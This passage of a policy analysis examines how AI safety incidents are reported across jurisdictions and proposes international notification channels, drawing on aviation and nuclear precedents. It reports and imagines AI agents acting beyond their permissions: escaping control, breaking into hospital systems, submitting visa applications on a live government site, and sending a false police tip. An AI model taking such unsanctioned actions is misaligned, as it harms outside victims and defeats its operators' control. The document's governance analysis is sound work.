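Domestic rules are weakest on military AI, where a misunderstanding between states could do the most damage. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a developer's contract with the Pentagon required it to keep an AI agent's escape secret, the developer could argue that it did not have to tell California.

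A government that trains its own model may avoid the rules altogether. The AI Act applies to public bodies that put a model on the market, but an intelligence agency would keep its model for internal use. In the United States, a national laboratory with no sales would not meet California's revenue threshold, and states generally cannot regulate the federal government.

The AI Act covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, which is why the Commission sent its questions to Chinese companies. A company with no European customers has little to fear from a fine or a sales ban, even if one of its AI agents breaks into a European hospital's computers. Similarly, California's courts usually have no power over a foreign company that does no business in the state.

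Models used only inside a company are harder to classify. California requires a public report when a developer releases a model, and giving a model to outside evaluators does not count as a release. But large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" they choose. State officials might therefore have known about an unreleased model, like the one Anthropic disclosed in August, before the public did, although the summaries need not describe the model in any detail.

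The AI Act does not cover testing and development before a model goes on the market. But models with systemic risk should always have to meet the relevant duties, according to one of the Act's recitals, the introductory notes that guide its interpretation. Virkkunen argues that the rules apply throughout a model's life. The Hugging Face attack would be a good test of her view, because the agents ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released.

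China's rules on generative AI exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their models to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore use a powerful model for its own research without filing it under these rules.

Trahan's revised bill would fill part of this gap in the United States. It would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

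### The White House accord

As written, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal models. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models during training and after release, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team is to check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

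The accord is a domestic arrangement, although Trump signed it too. No other state is a party, and the companies do not have to warn anyone abroad, so it is not an international confidence-building measure. It is also not regulation, because it is "not legally enforceable", though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and each company's reports go to its own board instead of a regulator. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

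The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law. Until then, consumer-protection law may be the only legal remedy for a broken promise. Bonta already argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices. If a signatory falsely claimed that an outside auditor had approved its controls, the FTC or a state could bring a similar case. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would be much harder to sue.

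## Connecting domestic rules to international measures

The first condition Triolo named to VOA for an incident channel is a domestic duty to report serious AI incidents, which neither the United States nor China fully meets. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the White House accord sets no deadline for reporting, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to inform the authorities of illegal content or misuse of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute. That duty does not clearly cover an agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computer systems unprompted, because nobody misused the agent and it produced no illegal content.

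American officials began to work on this in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a mistake by a model it was testing. Instead of filling in a practice form, the model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, has said it is considering mandatory reporting.

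### From the developer to the foreign victim

A domestic duty gets a report only as far as the developer's own government. Three more handovers have to work before a foreign hospital hears anything:

| Handover | Legal power | Definition | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to national authority | A duty to report by a deadline, and a power to demand logs | An AI system harmed someone or acted on another party's system without permission | Limits on using the report to punish the company |
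| National authority to the government's contact point | A duty to forward, including from a state to the federal government | The incident affects a person or system abroad | The same confidentiality as at the first authority |
| Contact point to foreign counterpart | Standing permission to send confidential facts | The threshold the two governments have agreed | A promise not to use the notice as evidence against the sender |
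| Foreign counterpart to the hospital | Authority to warn the hospital and make it keep its logs | Anything the hospital can act on | Privacy for patients |

California's SB 53 covers most of the first handover and part of the second. It allows but does not require state officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, and it does not list foreign governments among the permitted recipients. The September agreement between the United States and China provides a channel for the third handover but does not require either country to use it.

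The first duty should also bind government testers. In ten evaluation runs, UK AISI recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

### A Californian agent in a Kenyan hospital

Suppose that in December 2026 a large developer in California loses control of an agent during a test, and the agent locks the patient records of a hospital in Kenya. The day this happens is day 0. SB 53 produces these deadlines:

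| Harm at the hospital | Company finds out | California must hear by | Kenya must hear by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient injured, others still in danger | Day 0 | Day 1 | No deadline |
| One patient injured, danger over | Day 0 | Day 15 | No deadline |
| One patient injured, danger over | Day 74, the longest possible delay in the Medicare case | Day 89 | No deadline |
| Operations cancelled, nobody hurt | Any day | Probably no duty | No deadline |

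If every office forwarded the report on the day it arrived, Kenya would learn the cause on day 1 in the first case and day 89 in the third. It could hear on day 0 if the company called the hospital itself. No deadline applies, however, because SB 53 does not require the company, California or the federal government to tell Kenya. From January, the 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws will shorten the first step. A state would then hear by day 3 in the second case and day 77 in the third, but Kenya would still have no right to the information.

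The 24-hour deadline is also narrow, because SB 53 counts a loss of control only once someone has been hurt. If the agent has disabled the hospital's monitors but no patient has been harmed, the 24 hours have arguably not begun.

A hospital in Portugal would be better placed, because the developer would have to report the incident to the European Commission, and within two days if it has signed the code of practice. But the EU AI Act counts only a disruption that is "serious and irreversible" (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*), so a hospital that restores its records from a backup may not qualify. The company could also argue that an agent still being tested is not yet on the European market.

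Kenya could pass a similar law. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer and found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the group. But only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study were binding. Kenya would also struggle to enforce a duty against a company that sells nothing there.

The hospital may well be the first to notice a problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Kenya and California therefore need a channel that carries questions from Kenya as well as warnings from California. Without one, a victim might wait months to be told, as a recent American case shows. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company noticed in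 late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

### How aviation does it

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts advanced AI in the same "security-critical" class as civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life-sciences research. Aviation is the most useful model of these because it has rules both for getting reports from companies and for sharing information across borders.

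In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 governs the reporting of aviation incidents. Pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers must report certain events, such as a near collision, within 72 hours. Their employer has 72 hours from learning of the event to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it sends a preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months. The authority keeps names out of its database and shares the record with other EU states.

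Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes they report, and authorities may not use the reports to assign blame. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the regulation as proof that a law can require people to report and still treat them leniently.

An annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation covers the second half. If an airliner designed in France crashes in Kenya, Kenya notifies France, among others. France can send a representative to join the investigation and must supply relevant information if the investigators ask for it. A similar rule for AI would let Kenya notify the United States of the hospital break-in and oblige the US government to answer with the relevant facts from the developer's logs, so Kenya would no longer depend on a Californian official deciding to write.

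The comparison with aviation has limits. Investigators can identify an aircraft's manufacturer from the wreckage, but an AI agent may leave no trace of its developer. Aviation's leniency is also meant for individuals, such as a tired mechanic. An AI company often reports on decisions made by its own management, so giving it the same leniency would excuse too much.

Nuclear law offers a good rule for deciding which reports governments should share with other countries. In 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. A convention adopted that September requires a government to notify other states if a significant release of radiation may reach them. The duty depends on whether the release could cross a border, regardless of who was at fault.

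### One event, five definitions

Suppose the agent locked the hospital's records for two days and nobody was hurt. Whether this was an "incident" depends on whose definition applies:

| Definition | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes | It disrupted critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | The disruption was reversible |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Nobody died or was injured |
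| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Yes | The agent broke its operator's controls |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | It caused harm |

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is the obvious starting point for a common definition, since the organization built its reporting framework around it as a global benchmark. It works better as a shared list of harms for the written report than as a trigger for urgent warnings, because it also covers intellectual property violations and would require governments to warn others about copyright disputes.

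The American guidance, which NIST published with two security agencies, is voluntary. Hoefer explains that the guidance excludes actions directed mainly by an adversary, such as through instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads. That distinction is more useful to engineers than to duty officers, who have to act before they know the cause.

Governments' laws can differ, but they need to share a common core. It could be a single sentence covering any case in which an AI system has injured someone in another country, or has entered, changed or disrupted a computer system there without permission. Related events should count together. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found no way to do this in either SB 53 or the AI Act. Copies of one agent could therefore briefly disable forty clinics without any single outage reaching the threshold.

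Details of near misses can stay within the developer's country. Its government can learn from a case in which an AI agent almost escaped, and it could share yearly totals of near misses with other governments without revealing what each model can do.

### Accepting foreign tests

After the incident, Kenya will want to know whether the developer has fixed the agent. Kenya may have no laboratory that can test it, and the developer will not want to repeat the same test for every government that asks.

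Chemical regulators solved a similar problem in 1981. Under an OECD system called Mutual Acceptance of Data, each participating country must accept safety studies from the others if the studies used agreed methods and were done in a laboratory that the local government inspects. Each regulator can still ban a chemical that another allows, but it may not demand the same study again.

AI regulators could accept test data on the same terms. A foreign test should count if the testers identify the exact version of the agent, publish the method or share it in confidence, and let the receiving regulator rerun a small sample. The developer should not choose and pay the testers. Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry body or a government agency do both for American auditors, which would also make the auditors' findings more credible abroad.

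It is too early to require regulators to accept foreign test results, because the AI safety institutes have not agreed on standard tests. A regulator can start by accepting foreign results for a narrow question, such as whether a patch stopped one kind of break-in.

### Permission to share abroad

A confidentiality clause that encourages companies to report can also stop officials from warning others. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, provided they have an arrangement that adequately protects it. SB 53 has no such provision.

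A clause for urgent cases might read like this (the wording is invented):

> The office may give a foreign authority any fact needed to protect life, property or computer systems, even without the developer's consent. It must leave out model weights, source code and training methods, and must tell the developer within two days what it sent.

Companies should not be able to veto an urgent warning, because those with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so. For routine reports, the office can wait for the company to propose redactions, but should send its own version if the company misses a deadline. Governments should also sign the confidentiality arrangements that Article 78 of the EU AI Act calls for before an incident occurs, because there won't be time to negotiate them during one.

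### One office or several

The Super Intelligence Force brings together Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission with Emil Michael, the Defense Department official designing its reporting system. The task force's reported charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to notify the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. However, the task force is not a regulator, and its report is due around 12 February 2027.

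Lee and Hedlin describe a different problem in China, where several agencies share oversight and some lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned in 2024 that the technology ministry had no central picture of new AI harms and should not have to learn of them from the news.

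A single office gives developers and foreign governments one point of contact, but they have reason to distrust it if intelligence agencies run it. An agency that wants to exploit a software flaw may prefer not to warn a hospital that uses the software, and a company may fear that its report will go straight to a prosecutor. A civilian body should therefore run the office, with staff on loan from regulators and security agencies. If a security agency wants to delay a warning, its head should have to sign the request, and the delay should end after 48 hours.

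A small country can add AI incidents to the work of its national cyber emergency team. If a government prefers separate offices, it needs a rule that the first office to hear of an incident must tell the others within an hour.

### When a report can be used as evidence

In a candid report, a company explains what failed, when it found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use all of this against the company. Other developers will know that California is suing OpenAI over an attack that OpenAI itself traced to its agents.

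Penalties for not reporting can outweigh this fear only if they are large enough. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a report to cost it $10 million in lawsuits and lost contracts. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not make reporting the less expensive choice, even if the company were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine for a company of this size is $600 million, so a 2 per cent chance of the full fine would be enough, since the expected fine would be $12 million.

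A government has four broad choices:

- It can give full immunity to companies that report, which would produce the most reports but leave victims without redress.
- It can protect the report but not the underlying facts. A prosecutor could not use the notice in court but could still demand the logs.
- It can reduce the penalty for a prompt report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests such "good faith" credits, or liability protection, for companies that disclose near misses.
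- It can offer nothing and rely on fines.

The second and third choices work best together. A late or knowingly false report should lose both benefits. A 2015 US law already gives some legal protection to companies that share data on cyber threats. A draft federal AI bill of June 2026 would have extended that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

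### What the public gets to know

Keeping reports confidential also makes it harder for citizens to see whether a regulator acts on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have published official records of specific AI incidents that they received or handled since 2024. This is a better test than whether a reporting form exists, because a ministry can put a form online without reading what people submit.

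The hospital's patients should be told immediately what happened to their records, regardless of what the governments have agreed to keep confidential. For everyone else, the government could publish the main facts after 90 days, leaving out trade secrets and unpatched flaws. If it needs longer, it should have to explain why to a legislative committee. The weaker alternative is an anonymized annual summary like California's, which protects companies better but doesn't let readers check whether a particular victim was told.

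### If Congress overrides the states

In the United States, only state laws specifically require developers to report AI safety incidents. If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, the federal government would have little incident information to share through any international channel beyond what companies volunteered.

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's original bar on new state duties came with a federal duty for developers to report incidents. This could be an improvement for a hospital in Kenya, because reports would reach the U.S. federal government without first going through California's, and developers in every state would have the same duty.

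The state duties might end before a federal office was ready, or Congress might choose a narrower definition. The federal government would also become the only recipient, so an administration wanting to avoid embarrassment could keep an incident from both Kenya and other American authorities.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard and argues that conflicting rules hurt smaller businesses most. That argument is weak for the FRONTIER Act, which Broadband Breakfast reports covers only developers training models above 10²⁶ operations. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whose own bill would require incident reports, objects to a three-year ban on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as quoted in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The National Governors Association wants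 the federal government to handle risks of national and international scope and states to keep the areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision, which spares state laws that are more protective, would also expand incident reporting. It is not always clear which law is more protective. A 24-hour deadline for reporting deaths may help a foreign hospital less than a 72-hour deadline for reporting any unauthorized access. Congress could avoid much of the argument over which law is stronger by keeping the state duties until the federal office has operated for a year, then letting one report satisfy both state and federal requirements. SB 53 already allows California to accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

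### Where to start

A government with developers on its territory could proceed in this order:

1. Name one contact office and give its details to other governments and to developers. This takes days and usually needs no new law.
2. Ask developers for written promises to report incidents that reach another country, and for advance consent to pass on the basic facts. Washington could add both to the White House accord.
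3. Publish the one-sentence definition as guidance.
4. Rehearse the whole route with an invented hospital and a real foreign counterpart, timing each handover.
5. Pass a law that combines the duty to report, the duty to forward, permission to share abroad and limited protection for the report. Companies are likely to resist the duties without the protection, and the public has little reason to accept the protection without the duties.
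6. Sign confidentiality arrangements, first with the countries whose networks the developers' agents are most likely to reach. Agree to accept each other's tests later, one narrow question at a time.
7. After a year, publish how many incidents reached another country, how long each handover took and how many foreign victims were told.

A government with no AI developers in its country should start with the organizations that an incident could affect, such as hospitals, banks and utilities. It can require them to report suspicious AI agents to its cyber emergency team. It can also ask the US and Chinese governments in writing whom that team should contact. If its market is large enough to matter to AI companies, it can require them to report incidents on its territory as a condition of selling there.
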